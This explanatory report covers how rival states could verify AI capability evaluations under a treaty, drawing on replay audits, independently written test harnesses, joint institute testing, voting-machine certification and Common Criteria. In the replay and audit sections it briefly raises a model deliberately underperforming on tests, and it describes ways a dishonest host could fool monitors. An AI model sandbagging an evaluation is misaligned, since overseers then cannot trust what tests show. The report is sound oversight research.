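### Replaying fine-tuning

Some evaluations also involve fine-tuning the model, which means retraining it slightly, for example to bring out a skill that may be hidden. A host that did the fine-tuning on its own machines could skip part of it and leave the skill hidden.

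Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) apply replay to model training in *REPLAYAUDIT*. The company doing the training records every step and periodically saves the complete state, including the optimizer's running averages and the position in the data. It seals the records with hashes. The auditor picks steps at random and, for each one, restores the nearest earlier saved state and repeats the training up to that step. In separate experiments, Xia and colleagues reproduced 2,100 training steps exactly on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

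Random checks are weak when there are few bad steps. If an auditor picks 10 steps out of 200, the chance of picking a bad one is 5% if there is one, 23% if there are five and 41% if there are ten. Xia and colleagues try to improve the odds by concentrating on steps with unusual reported values. In two tests with altered learning rates, this cut the audit time needed for the same chance of picking a bad step by 49% and 67%. But skipped steps didn't stand out, and auditing for them this way took 38% longer than purely random checks. A dishonest host could also deliberately report smooth values. For a short fine-tuning run, two states would do better to repeat every step.

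### What a matching replay leaves open

A match shows that the recorded computation followed the specification. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate goal from checking that a model has the required properties. In an extreme example from Qin and colleagues, an engine that returns zeros for every prompt would be perfectly repeatable. Replay would also exactly reproduce a scorer's wrong rejection of a correct answer, the results of tasks that are too easy, and a model's deliberate underperformance.

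If a fault in Nvidia's closed libraries makes the model less capable, a rerun on the same chips with the same libraries will reproduce the fault and so fail to reveal it. A rerun on another maker's chips might reveal it, but the results could be compared only approximately. The parties could replay the whole test exactly on matching chips and also use Token-DiFR to check some of the replies on different ones.

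A match also does not show that the host submitted the model it actually uses. To check this, the parties could collect some replies from the host's public service and replay them with the tested weights. They would not need the sampling seeds for replies generated at temperature zero, but Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest provider could run the proper model only for requests at that setting. The service would therefore have to use recorded seeds for ordinary requests as well. This check would not detect a model that the host uses only in secret, because the monitor could not collect its replies.

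## Separate tools built by each party

Replay reproduces a scorer's mistakes because it runs the same scorer again. A tool that somebody else wrote might not make the same mistakes. The two states could agree on a written specification, each write a harness that follows it, and run both on the host's model, instead of certifying one harness together. In the invented example, the specification would fix the 400 tasks, the token limit and the meaning of a pass, and leave the rest to each government's programmers.

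### What a second tool adds and costs

Suppose the host has doctored its harness to report 78 solved tasks when the model has solved 88. The monitor's harness reports 88, so the monitor learns that something is wrong without reading the host's code. A saboteur would have to plant matching faults in two programs, written by different people in different countries, to fool both states. The second harness can have faults, like the second compiler in Wheeler's method, as long as they differ from those in the first.

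However, both harnesses would depend on the same inference engine, drivers and chips. If the host weakened the model, both harnesses would correctly report a low score.

The host would also have to check two tools for leaks. Even programmers it trusts could have made a mistake in its own tool, and the monitor's harness would send its own prompts and read every reply. The host would have to review that harness without having helped to design it, and again after every update. As with two makes of TEE, using both tools would raise the risk that one of them leaked secrets. The monitor would need to protect its harness with the same attestation or guards as a shared one, because it would be running in the host's building.

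The two parties' tools could disagree even if everybody was honest. If each harness ran the model afresh, the scores could differ by chance. With a standard deviation of about eight tasks in each score, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 11 tasks. The two teams might also have read the specification differently.

Engineers who use pairs of programs usually have a safe response when the two disagree. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* mentions a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red if its two programs gave different results. A treaty has no equally safe response. If disagreement blocked a model's release, the monitor could block any model by writing a tool that disagreed with the host's. If disagreement allowed the release, the host could use the same tactic to get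 any model released. A third tool from an international inspectorate could break the tie, but the host would then have three tools to clear.

### The test of independence

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper is the classic test of whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine one specification for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students, who were told not to discuss the work with each other, wrote 27 versions. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that a shared set would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program that had already undergone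 several million tests.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on about 0.07% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 126 times. They actually did so 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight versions failed together.

Programs written far apart still failed on the same inputs. One from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from Irvine failed on all of them. Four of the 27 programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.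 They did not blame the specification for these faults. Two teams writing a harness could likewise both forget to handle an empty reply, or an answer that ends exactly at the token limit.

The same data also support having a second program. There are 162 ways to pair a Virginia version with an Irvine one, and by the published counts the average pair failed together on about 11 inputs in a million. If the versions failed independently, that figure would be less than one, but the average single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million.

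Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students objected that the programming was casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small. They also cited a later UCLA study of six programs, in which the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answer that the UCLA study counted identical faults and did not test whether failures coincided. Faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs can still cause both to fail on the same input. They also cite a NASA-led experiment in which John Kelly, one of the critics, took part. It ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. This second result makes the original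 hard to dismiss as a product of careless students, although both experiments used small programs, and neither shows how strongly the failures of two professional harnesses would be related. In 2005, Michael Lyu, another of the original critics, and his co-authors Cai and Vouk still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

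Mark Joseph, another of the critics, objected that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers, which would not mislead anyone comparing them. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no usable answer has still failed. That is true of an aircraft in flight, but Joseph's objection matters more for a treaty, because two states would welcome a disagreement that exposed a fault. It doesn't apply to individual pass-or-fail marks, though, because two scorers that both get a mark wrong necessarily agree.

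### How a common cause erodes the benefit

Suppose each harness has a 5% chance of reporting that a model complies when it does not. If the errors are independent, the chance that both tools miss the same breach is 0.05², or 0.25%, which is 20 times better than one tool. But part of the 5% may come from something the tools share, such as an ambiguous sentence in the specification, a wrong answer in the task set or a Python library that both teams used. If p is the chance that one tool misses the breach and β is the share of that chance with a common cause, the chance that both miss it is roughly

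βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term covers errors that affect both tools at once, and the second covers separate errors that happen to coincide.

| Share of errors with a common cause | Chance that both tools miss the breach | Improvement over one tool |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.25% | 20 times |
| 10% | 0.70% | 7 times |
| 20% | 1.16% | 4 times |
| 50% | 2.56% | 2 times |
| 100% | 5% | None |

When the common share is 20%, adding a third tool lowers the risk only from 1.16% to just over 1%, so the parties would gain more by rechecking the tasks and the specification. The common share works out to under 2% in Knight and Leveson's cross-university pairs, but it would probably be higher for two harnesses because they would use the same tasks and answers.

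Writing a second tool is now cheaper. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have greatly reduced the cost of creating programs, and that people have begun generating many versions from one specification. But if both governments' programmers relied on the same model, the mistakes it tends to make would be another common cause of errors in both tools.

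### Three versions of one benchmark

A more detailed specification would reduce honest disagreement, but it would also make the programs more alike. Knight and Leveson's specification did not say which methods to use. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, and Knight and Leveson thought the resulting designs were practically identical.

Programmers who share only a test's questions can get different scores for the same model. This happened in 2023 with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with four options each. Users of Hugging Face's public ranking of models noticed that LLaMA, a model from Meta, scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compares the scores of eight models on three implementations of MMLU: one from the benchmark's creators, one from Stanford's HELM project,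 and one from a harness built by EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory. The table gives the results for four of the models.

| Model | Original | HELM | EleutherAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

The prompts differed slightly, and the programs also decided differently which answer the model had chosen. The original program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, so the model could be marked correct even if it would have written some other word. HELM took what the model was most likely to write next and marked it wrong unless it was the right letter. EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including their text.

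The choice of program could have decided whether a model met a treaty limit, as it could have with GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3. It even changed the order of the models, with EleutherAI's program putting Falcon-40B first. These models are long out of date, but the choice of program probably matters more for an intrusion test, which leaves programmers many more decisions than a multiple-choice question does.

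The original and HELM used different methods but agreed to within 2.5 percentage points on all eight models, which is encouraging. EleutherAI's maintainers later changed their program to work like the original and match its numbers. That ended the confusion, but any fault in the original method would now affect both programs.

### The institutes' joint tests

Governments have some experience testing the same model together, but only with other friendly governments. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began work in November 2024 and has since been renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the United States, Britain, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China.

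The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' pilot exercise came closest to using separate tools. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on three public benchmarks. NIST, the standards agency that houses the American institute, says that technical experts met weekly and each team documented its choices, such as the randomness and maximum length of the model's replies. The benchmarks were probably too easy for the model, but Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* says the aim was to learn about joint testing rather than to produce new results. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reports that the exercise raised the issue of how minor differences in method can affect results.

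The American and British institutes also examined an Anthropic model before its release that October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the work as "separate but complementary tests". Dividing the work this way is sensible for allies, but when two tests measure different things, the results of one can't be used to verify the results of the other.

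A second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, and six other members took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) gives the fullest account of the third exercise, which tested agents. In the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and EU offices ran two open models on the same 119 intrusion tasks. Starting from a common baseline, each office varied settings such as the token limit, the prompts and the available tools. Raising the temperature reduced one model's success but made little difference to the other's. If a treaty specification left the temperature open, the parties could therefore disagree about some models and not others.

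By reading transcripts from the exercise, the investigators also found faults in the tasks. One prompt gave the name of a file to use as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test machine could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of problems like these in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's, though Seah and colleagues think the tasks were still solvable by other routes. Three offices that used the same faulty tasks could have agreed perfectly on a score that was too low.

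The other part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of personal information, shows how difficult it would be to use separate AI scorers. Singapore ran 156 tasks in each of nine languages, and two AI models and human annotators judged the agents' behaviour. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. Even at 15%, a scorer would differ from a human on 60 of 400 tasks, and ten falsified results would be hard to detect among those differences. The two AI judges also tended to err in the same direction, usually by being too lenient, although both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin Chinese. Agreement between two such scorers, each supplied by a different state, would therefore be weaker evidence than it seemed.

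The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed its first guidance document on best practice, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network's members can discuss their code every week and correct mistakes together. Rivals could do this for the specification, but doing it for the code would remove much of the independence they wanted.

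### Middle courses

The states could share most of the tool and duplicate only the parts where independence is most useful. A common harness with separate scorers would take the least work. The harness would run each task once and record the attempt, and both scorers would mark the same recording inside the information barrier, so chance differences between runs could not affect the comparison. The barrier could release the agreed score and the number of tasks on which the scorers differed, without showing anyone the transcripts. For a task with a secret phrase, each scorer might be a page of code, so the host would have little more to check. This arrangement would expose a scorer that marked ten successes as failures, but not a common harness that had cut those ten attempts short, because both scorers would see the same incomplete recordings.

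The two states could also share a small core program and each write its own wrapper for it. Only the core could reach the model or send anything out of the building. It would pass prompts to the model, sign and record the replies, and enforce the token limit. Each wrapper would set the wording of the prompts, supply the tools and score the answers. The host could concentrate its search for leaks on the core, and the monitor could change its wrapper without renegotiating the whole agreement. But a wrapper could still send prompts that elicit secrets, so the host would have to withhold the transcripts from the monitor or inspect them before releasing any. The core would also need the most careful joint review, since a fault there would affect both wrappers.

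The parties could instead use one certified tool for the whole test and a second on a random sample. They should draw the sample after the first tool's results have been committed, and make it about as large as the sample of sealed logs. The second tool should reprocess the recorded attempts rather than have the model repeat the tasks. In the third joint exercise, each of the two models solved about half of the 79 tasks in the easier benchmark in some of its ten attempts and failed them in others, so a failure followed by a success would prove very little.

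Two complete harnesses would be most useful before the treaty test, in trials on known models, where both teams could use the transcripts to trace each disagreement to its cause. The teams could also try Brotz's suggestion that one organisation blind-test what another has developed. For example, each team could run a mixture of genuine and altered recordings through the other's harness, then count the genuine ones it accepted and the altered ones it detected.

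## Voting-system certification and its failures

Writing two complete harnesses is expensive, and elections show that opposing parties can accept a count from a single program that none of them wrote. Because the ballot is secret, the parties can't check the total by asking each voter, just as a monitor that receives only a score can't check it against the transcripts. For decades, the United States has tested voting machines before they are used, and officials and researchers have documented failures at almost every stage.

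### How the United States certifies a voting system

The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency, has run the national programme since 2007. A system goes through six steps:

1. The EAC adopts a standard, the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG). Advisory boards and the public comment on a draft before the commissioners vote.
2. A manufacturer applies, chooses a laboratory that the EAC has accredited, and pays it.
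3. The laboratory reviews the source code, tests the machines and reports to the EAC, which decides whether the system passes.
4. The laboratory compiles the reviewed code in a documented environment, a step known as the trusted build. EAC's *Voting System Test Laboratory Program Manual, Version 3.0* (2023) requires it to deposit the source, the finished program, their hashes and a description of the build environment with the EAC.
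5. Each state decides for itself whether to approve the system. Some require federal certification and others don't.
6. Counties compare the hashes of the software on their machines with those from the trusted build.

The EAC's *Certificate of Conformance* (2026) for Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0 applies only to that version in the configuration that the laboratory evaluated. The EAC gives no warranty.

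Each stage also depends on the one before. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist who examined the same system for Texas, explains in *Examination Report on the Hart Verity Vanguard 1.0 Voting System* (2025) that the state's examiners have neither the time nor the resources to read the source code, so they rely on the laboratory's report. The counties rely on the laboratory for their trusted hashes, which they receive through the EAC and the state.

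Before an election, Texas counties must check ten devices of each type or 5% of them, whichever is fewer, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation* (2026). A county with 60 ballot-marking devices therefore checks three. If somebody had altered six of the 60, a random sample of three would include at least one altered device only about 28% of the time.

### Diebold, Ciber and the California review

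In late 2003, California's Secretary of State audited 17 counties that used machines from Diebold, a large manufacturer, and found uncertified software in all of them. In three counties, the software had not passed federal testing either. Diebold later paid $2.6 million to settle a lawsuit in the state. Nobody had checked in the field before elections that the installed software matched the certified version, so the laboratory's testing did not cover the software the counties were using. Incentives probably contributed, because a company that services its own machines can install a fix much faster than it can get one approved.

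Ciber, the laboratory that had tested most of the country's electronic voting systems, failed to get interim accreditation from the EAC in 2006. The New York Times made this public only in January 2007. Computerwoche's *New York halts e-voting machine testing* reports that the EAC blamed problems with Ciber's documentation and at first declined to release its audit. New York, which had hired Ciber under a $3 million contract, stopped the company's tests.

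The EAC ended Ciber's application that June. In a letter to state officials, EAC (2007) gave an unreported change in key staff as the reason and also mentioned "a number of nonconformities". After a new assessment, NIST (2008) proposed accrediting Ciber after all. Two months later, federal assessors found that a second laboratory, SysTest, had not properly documented and validated its test methods, according to Route Fifty's *Lab certifying voting equipment failed to meet requirements* (2008).

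Incentives may make such problems worse, because a laboratory that finds too many faults could lose customers. Ciber's documentation problems don't prove that it passed bad machines to please its customers, however. Two states could avoid this conflict of interest by paying for a laboratory jointly or by each using its own. They would also have to decide what happens to existing certificates when a laboratory turns out to be unreliable, since Ciber's trouble cast doubt on systems that were already in use.

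California's Top-to-Bottom Review in 2007 found security flaws that earlier tests had missed. The state hired researchers, led by the University of California, to attack voting systems from Diebold, Hart and Sequoia that had already passed federal testing and won state approval. The researchers defeated the security of all three and found that malicious code from a single machine could spread through the central election computer to other machines. In August, the state withdrew its approval of the systems and allowed them back only under strict conditions.

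Both the standard and the laboratories had failed. Federal testing had concentrated on whether the machines worked in normal use, and the laboratories had not attacked them as a determined opponent would. The manufacturers objected that the researchers had source code and unlimited access to the machines, and faced none of the guards or seals used in a real election. This objection was reasonable for outside attackers but less so for insiders. It would have little force under an AI treaty, because the host would have both the source code and the machines.

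### A hash check that could not fail

In August 2020, Brian Mechler, another Texas examiner, accidentally found a fault while checking machines from ES&S, a major American manufacturer. He forgot to copy the file of trusted hashes onto the USB drive, but the company's script still reported that the machine's software matched them.

*Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0* (Mechler, 2020) explains the cause. The script used diff, a standard program that prints any differences between two files. When one file was missing, diff sent an error message through a separate channel that the script ignored. The script received no list of differences, so it reported a match. The scripts for several other ES&S machines had the same fault.

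Mechler also learned that ES&S staff had done the hash checks for some customers. For the central election computers, the company's instructions told users to record hashes just after installation and compare later hashes with them. This could reveal a later change, but not that the wrong software had been installed to begin with. He still recommended certification, and urged counties to do the checks themselves with two people present.

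Appel and Greenhalgh, in *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing*, point out that federal certification had not caught the faulty script, and that ES&S's sales contract voided the warranty unless the company itself carried out the acceptance tests, which gave the vendor control over checks of its own product. In a comment on the article, Greenhalgh quotes an earlier warning from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the EAC had no standard criteria for judging such tools. The field check failed because of a bug, but the standard had left the checking tool largely untested.

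Two states could have caught this bug in minutes by testing the hash checker with a missing file, an empty file and an altered program. They should run these tests on any hash checker and reject it unless it reports a failure each time. Each state should also bring its own copy of the trusted hashes. When Texas later checked an ES&S update, the hashes matched, but the Secretary of State's examiners found that the company was still supplying the trusted hashes on its own disc.

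Hart's newer machines allow several kinds of check, and Appel describes the limits of each.

| Check | How it works | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in tool | The voting program hashes its own part of the memory card | An altered program that reports the approved hash |
| Manual check | An official hashes the voting program on a separate computer | Changes to the operating system |
| Extended manual check | The official also hashes the operating system and start-up files | Changes to the firmware that starts the machine |
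| Automatic check at start-up | The firmware checks the operating system, which checks the voting program | Any of these changes, if somebody has altered the firmware |

The extended check also cannot compare a machine's system files with one national list, because each machine encrypts them with a different key and their hashes therefore differ. Officials can still see whether the files have changed since installation. Appel recommends audits of paper ballots as the best defence against altered firmware.

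### Recertification after changes

Because a certificate covers one exact version, even a security patch can require a new approval. The version Mechler examined, EVS 6.1.1.0, was an update that included the critical Windows security patches available when the laboratory tested it. The EAC had certified the previous version ten months earlier, according to its *Certified Voting Systems* (2026). If Microsoft released another patch the day after the tests, counties would have to wait for another approval or run an uncertified version.

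Hart's first update to Vanguard took a similar amount of time, almost 11 months. Hart applied in August 2025, the EAC accepted the application more than three months later, in November, and EAC (2026) lists the certification date as 26 June 2026.

The EAC has a shorter procedure for minor, or "de minimis", changes. It used to apply this procedure mainly to hardware, because a software change often requires a new version and build. EAC (2019) set out how the procedure could also cover small software changes. If the EAC decides that a change isn't minor, the manufacturer must submit it for testing and certification as a modification.

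Recent approvals show how broad the category is. In June 2026, the EAC approved a new power cord for a device used in 17 certified ES&S systems. In October, it approved what EAC (2026) calls a minor software change to Hart's Adapt, a ballot-marking device for voters with disabilities. The change affected how the device handles provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible. Appel had objected to the Adapt's handling of those ballots a year earlier.

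For an AI harness, the two states could classify each change by the component it affects rather than by its size, and exclude changes to the scorer, the time limits and the sandbox from the shorter procedure. An urgent repair to any of these would need the temporary approval suggested for pinned software.

### The slow arrival of VVSG 2.0

The EAC adopted VVSG 2.0 in February 2021 but did not certify the first system to it, Vanguard 1.0, until July 2025. Smartmatic's VSR1 2.1 followed in November 2025 and Vanguard 1.1 in June 2026. In April 2026, only two of the 88 systems on the EAC's list met the new standard. By late November, seven more were going through the certification programme, according to the EAC's *Voting Systems Under Test* (2026).

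Most counties therefore still use machines that meet older rules. ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) states that all of the company's systems now in use are certified under VVSG 1.0, which dates from 2005. The EAC still allows certain updates to these systems, including security fixes. It is also reviewing a draft of VVSG 2.1.

Security requirements have improved in the meantime. Appel thinks Vanguard's design is close to the state of the art and should be much harder to attack than the machines of the early 2000s. A law passed for 2026 also requires penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system, as the California researchers did. But a treaty standard that took more than four years to produce its first certificate would be far too slow for AI tasks.

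### Software independence

In *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (2006), the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and John Wack of NIST propose a way to depend less on this testing. They accept that software faults may go undetected, but require that such a fault cannot cause an "undetectable change or error in an election outcome". If a corrupt program changes who wins, there must be other evidence that would expose the change.

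VVSG 2.0 requires software independence. A touchscreen machine that stores votes only in its memory fails this requirement, because its software could change both the votes and the total. An optical scanner meets it if voters mark paper ballots and officials keep them safe, since people can count the paper without the scanner. Some systems instead use cryptography to let voters check that the count includes their encrypted votes.

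Rivest and Wack also define a stronger version, in which officials can correct the outcome without rerunning the election. Hand-marked ballots usually make this possible. If the evidence shows only that something went wrong, officials may have to repeat the election.

The paper ballot has to record what the voter wanted. Appel notes that people who vote on touchscreens often don't check the printed ballot carefully, so a corrupt machine could print the wrong names and leave false evidence for the recount. He therefore recommends that everyone who can mark a ballot by hand do so.

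### How a risk-limiting audit works

In a risk-limiting audit, officials check an election's outcome by hand, examining randomly chosen paper ballots until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count all the ballots. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will accept a wrong winner.

Suppose the machine count shows Alice beating Bob 60% to 40%, and the risk limit is 5%. In one common method, officials start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.2 (60% divided by 50%) for each ballot for Alice and by 0.8 (40% divided by 50%) for each ballot for Bob. They stop when the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 5%.

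If the first 150 ballots include 90 for Alice and 60 for Bob, the result is

1.2⁹⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰ ≈ 20.5

and the audit confirms Alice's win. If the election had really been a tie, each ballot would be equally likely to multiply the number by 1.2 or 0.8. The average multiplier would be exactly 1, so the number would not tend to grow on average, and its chance of ever reaching 20 would be at most 1 in 20. If Bob had actually won, the chance would be smaller still.

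The sample size depends mainly on how close the election was. A 60–40 result takes about 150 ballots on average, whether people cast one hundred thousand or ten million. A 51–49 result takes about 15,000.

### What could serve as the paper ballot in an AI test

The closest equivalent is a sealed recording of the model's replies, provided a separate device makes it before the harness handles them. A corrupt scorer could still report a false total, but people could score the recorded replies themselves.

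In the invented example, suppose the scorer reports 40 successes and 360 failures. For the model to have solved more than the permitted 80 tasks, at least 41 of those failures would have to be successes. Inspectors could check 24 of the 360, chosen at random, for the secret phrase. If 41 or more were wrong, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they found even one error, they would mark every attempt again.

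A score close to the limit would need a much larger audit. If the scorer reports 78 successes, three false failures out of 322 would be enough to hide a breach, and inspectors would have to read 203 of the 322 for the same 95% chance. The host might as well let them read all 322, but that would reveal its model's reasoning, a far greater disclosure than a county makes by showing anonymous ballots.

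The recording is also less independent than a hand-marked ballot. A voter marks the paper before any voting software handles it, but the model's replies come from the host's inference engine, which the host may have tampered with. Replay on a trusted machine could provide a second record.

Even a complete and genuine recording of an AI test may not show what the model can do. In an election, the valid ballots determine who should win, but an AI test only samples the model's abilities, and the model may fail on purpose.

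The states could still make the scorer software-independent by using only tasks whose answers people can check and letting inspectors read enough of the recordings. They could do the same for much of the harness by checking the recorded prompts and the length of each attempt against what they had agreed.

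## Common Criteria and the mutual recognition of certificates

American states can rely on the EAC's certificates because it is a federal commission. Two rival governments have no common authority, so each would have to decide whether to believe the other's certificates. Friendly governments have accepted one another's security certificates since the late 1990s, using the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems.

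### From application to certificate

In March 2018, the Spanish company Panda Security completed an evaluation of a program that watches how other applications behave and classifies them. The Spanish government's report on it is in sec-certs, a collection of certification documents run by Czech researchers.

A company first writes a security target, a document that states which part of the product it wants evaluated, the threats that part should resist and the security functions that part has. The evaluators check that part only against those claims. Companies often start from a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls, but Panda did not use one.

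The company may also choose an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7. At higher levels, the evaluators examine more evidence about the design and the code. As Common Criteria India points out, a higher level doesn't necessarily mean better security. Panda chose EAL2, with an added requirement on how it repairs flaws.

Next, the company hires a laboratory that a government has licensed to do evaluations, and pays for the work, as voting machine makers do. The laboratory sets up the product by following the company's manual, tests it and looks for weaknesses. Panda's program passed its evaluation at a laboratory called Applus. The national scheme, the government body that oversees the laboratories, then reviews the laboratory's work and decides whether to issue a certificate. Spain's scheme is part of its intelligence service.

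The public can read the security target and the scheme's report, but not the laboratory's full technical report. Patel (2026), in *SoK*, describes the process from experience as an evaluator at one American laboratory between 2019 and 2021. Evaluations take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Many stall because the product doesn't match its documents. For example, a security target may list 12 encryption options when the product offers only nine. The study explains how evaluations go wrong, but one laboratory's experience can't establish how often this happens.

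### What the members accept from each other

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) had 36 participants when Cyprus joined in August 2025, according to the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events*. Only some of them issue certificates (18 in March 2023), and the rest only accept them. Britain still accepts other members' certificates but stopped issuing its own in 2019 because its cyber security agency thought evaluating individual products was becoming less relevant.

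Members of the Common Criteria arrangement check each other's certification schemes instead of each other's products. Before a new scheme's certificates are recognized abroad, experts from established schemes observe it carrying out real evaluations, and they reassess it periodically afterward. If the scheme is competent, the other members accept its certificates without repeating the evaluations.

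Members recognize each other's certificates only up to a set assurance level, which was originally EAL4. Since 2014, the limit has been EAL2, except for products that meet a collaborative protection profile written by an international group of experts, for which it is still EAL4. According to the Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products*, members treat a higher-level certificate without such a profile as equivalent to EAL2. At that level, evaluators assume an attacker with limited time, ordinary equipment and public knowledge. The IAEA assumes a plant operator backed by a state, which is much closer to what an AI treaty would face.

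A member may also refuse, on national security grounds, to recognise a certificate for a product it wants to use to protect classified information. The older European agreement, SOG-IS (1999), similarly let a member refuse "in respect of that application only". Governments could easily invoke such a clause for a harness that runs beside a frontier model's weights.

### SOG-IS and EUCC

Some European governments went further under SOG-IS, accepting each other's certificates up to EAL4 for most products and at higher levels for certain technical domains, such as smart cards (Viou, 2026). In those domains, their experts maintained a shared and partly confidential catalogue of attacks so that every laboratory would try the same ones. Two rival states would find this hard to copy, because each would have to disclose its best attacks, which the other could use as weapons.

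The European Union has since replaced SOG-IS with its own scheme, EUCC. Members have been able to issue EUCC certificates since 27 February 2025, according to ENISA (2025). atsec's *One year of EUCC* reports that the EU's national schemes had to stop issuing new certificates of their own in March 2026. atsec, a private company, may now issue certificates at EUCC's "high" level. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets out how certification bodies assess each other and when the EU may make recognition agreements with non-EU countries.

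EU members have also argued about whether a certificate for cloud services should cover non-technical risks, such as a foreign government's legal power over the provider. A Commission proposal of January 2026 would limit certification to technical risks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). A certificate limited to technical risks would not have prevented the American ban on Kaspersky, which was partly about Russian law.

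### China and Russia

Neither China nor Russia belongs to the CCRA, although both have national standards based on the Common Criteria. Part 5 of China's standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *GB/T 18336.5-2024* (2024), has the same title as Part 5 of the international standard, "Pre-defined packages of security requirements". Chinese and American engineers could therefore write a protection profile in terms that both already use.

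China requires certain products to be certified or tested in China before they are sold there. The requirement covers four kinds of network equipment and 34 kinds of security product, according to the EU SME Centre, and software for critical infrastructure may need a separate review. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Cybersecurity 2026* that if a maker sells one of these security products without approval, the authorities can stop the sales and confiscate the proceeds. According to CSIS's *How Chinese Cybersecurity Standards Impact Doing Business In China*, many standards are officially only recommended but necessary in practice, and regulators may consider Chinese products safer because they are more "controllable".

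In Russia, the agency FSTEC certifies security products for government use, and the higher grades require laboratories to search the source code for undeclared functions. Reuters reported in 2017 that Cisco, IBM and SAP had let Russian-approved laboratories read their code. Symantec had refused because it doubted the laboratory was independent of the government.

Symantec's doubt would apply in both directions. Canada's scheme belongs to its signals intelligence agency, and the American one to the National Security Agency (NSA). Analysts have linked China's main evaluation centre to its Ministry of State Security. If the United States and China recognised each other's certificates, each would rely on a report from a body linked to the other's intelligence services.

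### ROCA and EUCLEAK

Even among friends, a certificate can be wrong about the product. In 2017, researchers disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a program library that the German chipmaker Infineon supplied with its security chips. The library created keys for RSA, an encryption method that depends on two secret prime numbers. To save time, it chose only primes of the form

p = kM + (65537ᵃ mod M)

where M is the product of the first several dozen primes, and k and a are whole numbers. This left far fewer possibilities than a random choice would, so an attacker could work out a 2,048-bit private key from the public one with an estimated $20,000 to $40,000 of rented computing. Laboratories had evaluated these chips at high assurance levels.

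The flaw affected roughly three-quarters of a million Estonian identity cards. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Estonia missed an early warning. A memo sent to all EU members in June 2017 named two affected products and the company that had assembled them, but not Infineon. Estonia's cards used a different certified chip with the same library, and the Estonian government learned of the problem only in September. The paper's software linked 16 certificates directly to the flaw and found 119 others that referred to those 16. Even so, tracing the Estonian card took an expert who knew that the affected products shared the library. A software bill of materials attached to each certificate would have made the link easier to find.

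EUCLEAK, which the French security company NinjaLab disclosed in September 2024, was another flaw in Infineon's library. One step in creating a digital signature took slightly more or less time depending on secret numbers. Someone who opened a device and recorded its electromagnetic signals for a few minutes could calculate the private key. The equipment cost about €11,000. Many YubiKeys, small devices for logging in securely, were vulnerable, and their owners could not update them. Infineon had already written a fix, but as far as NinjaLab knew, the fix had not yet passed Common Criteria evaluation.

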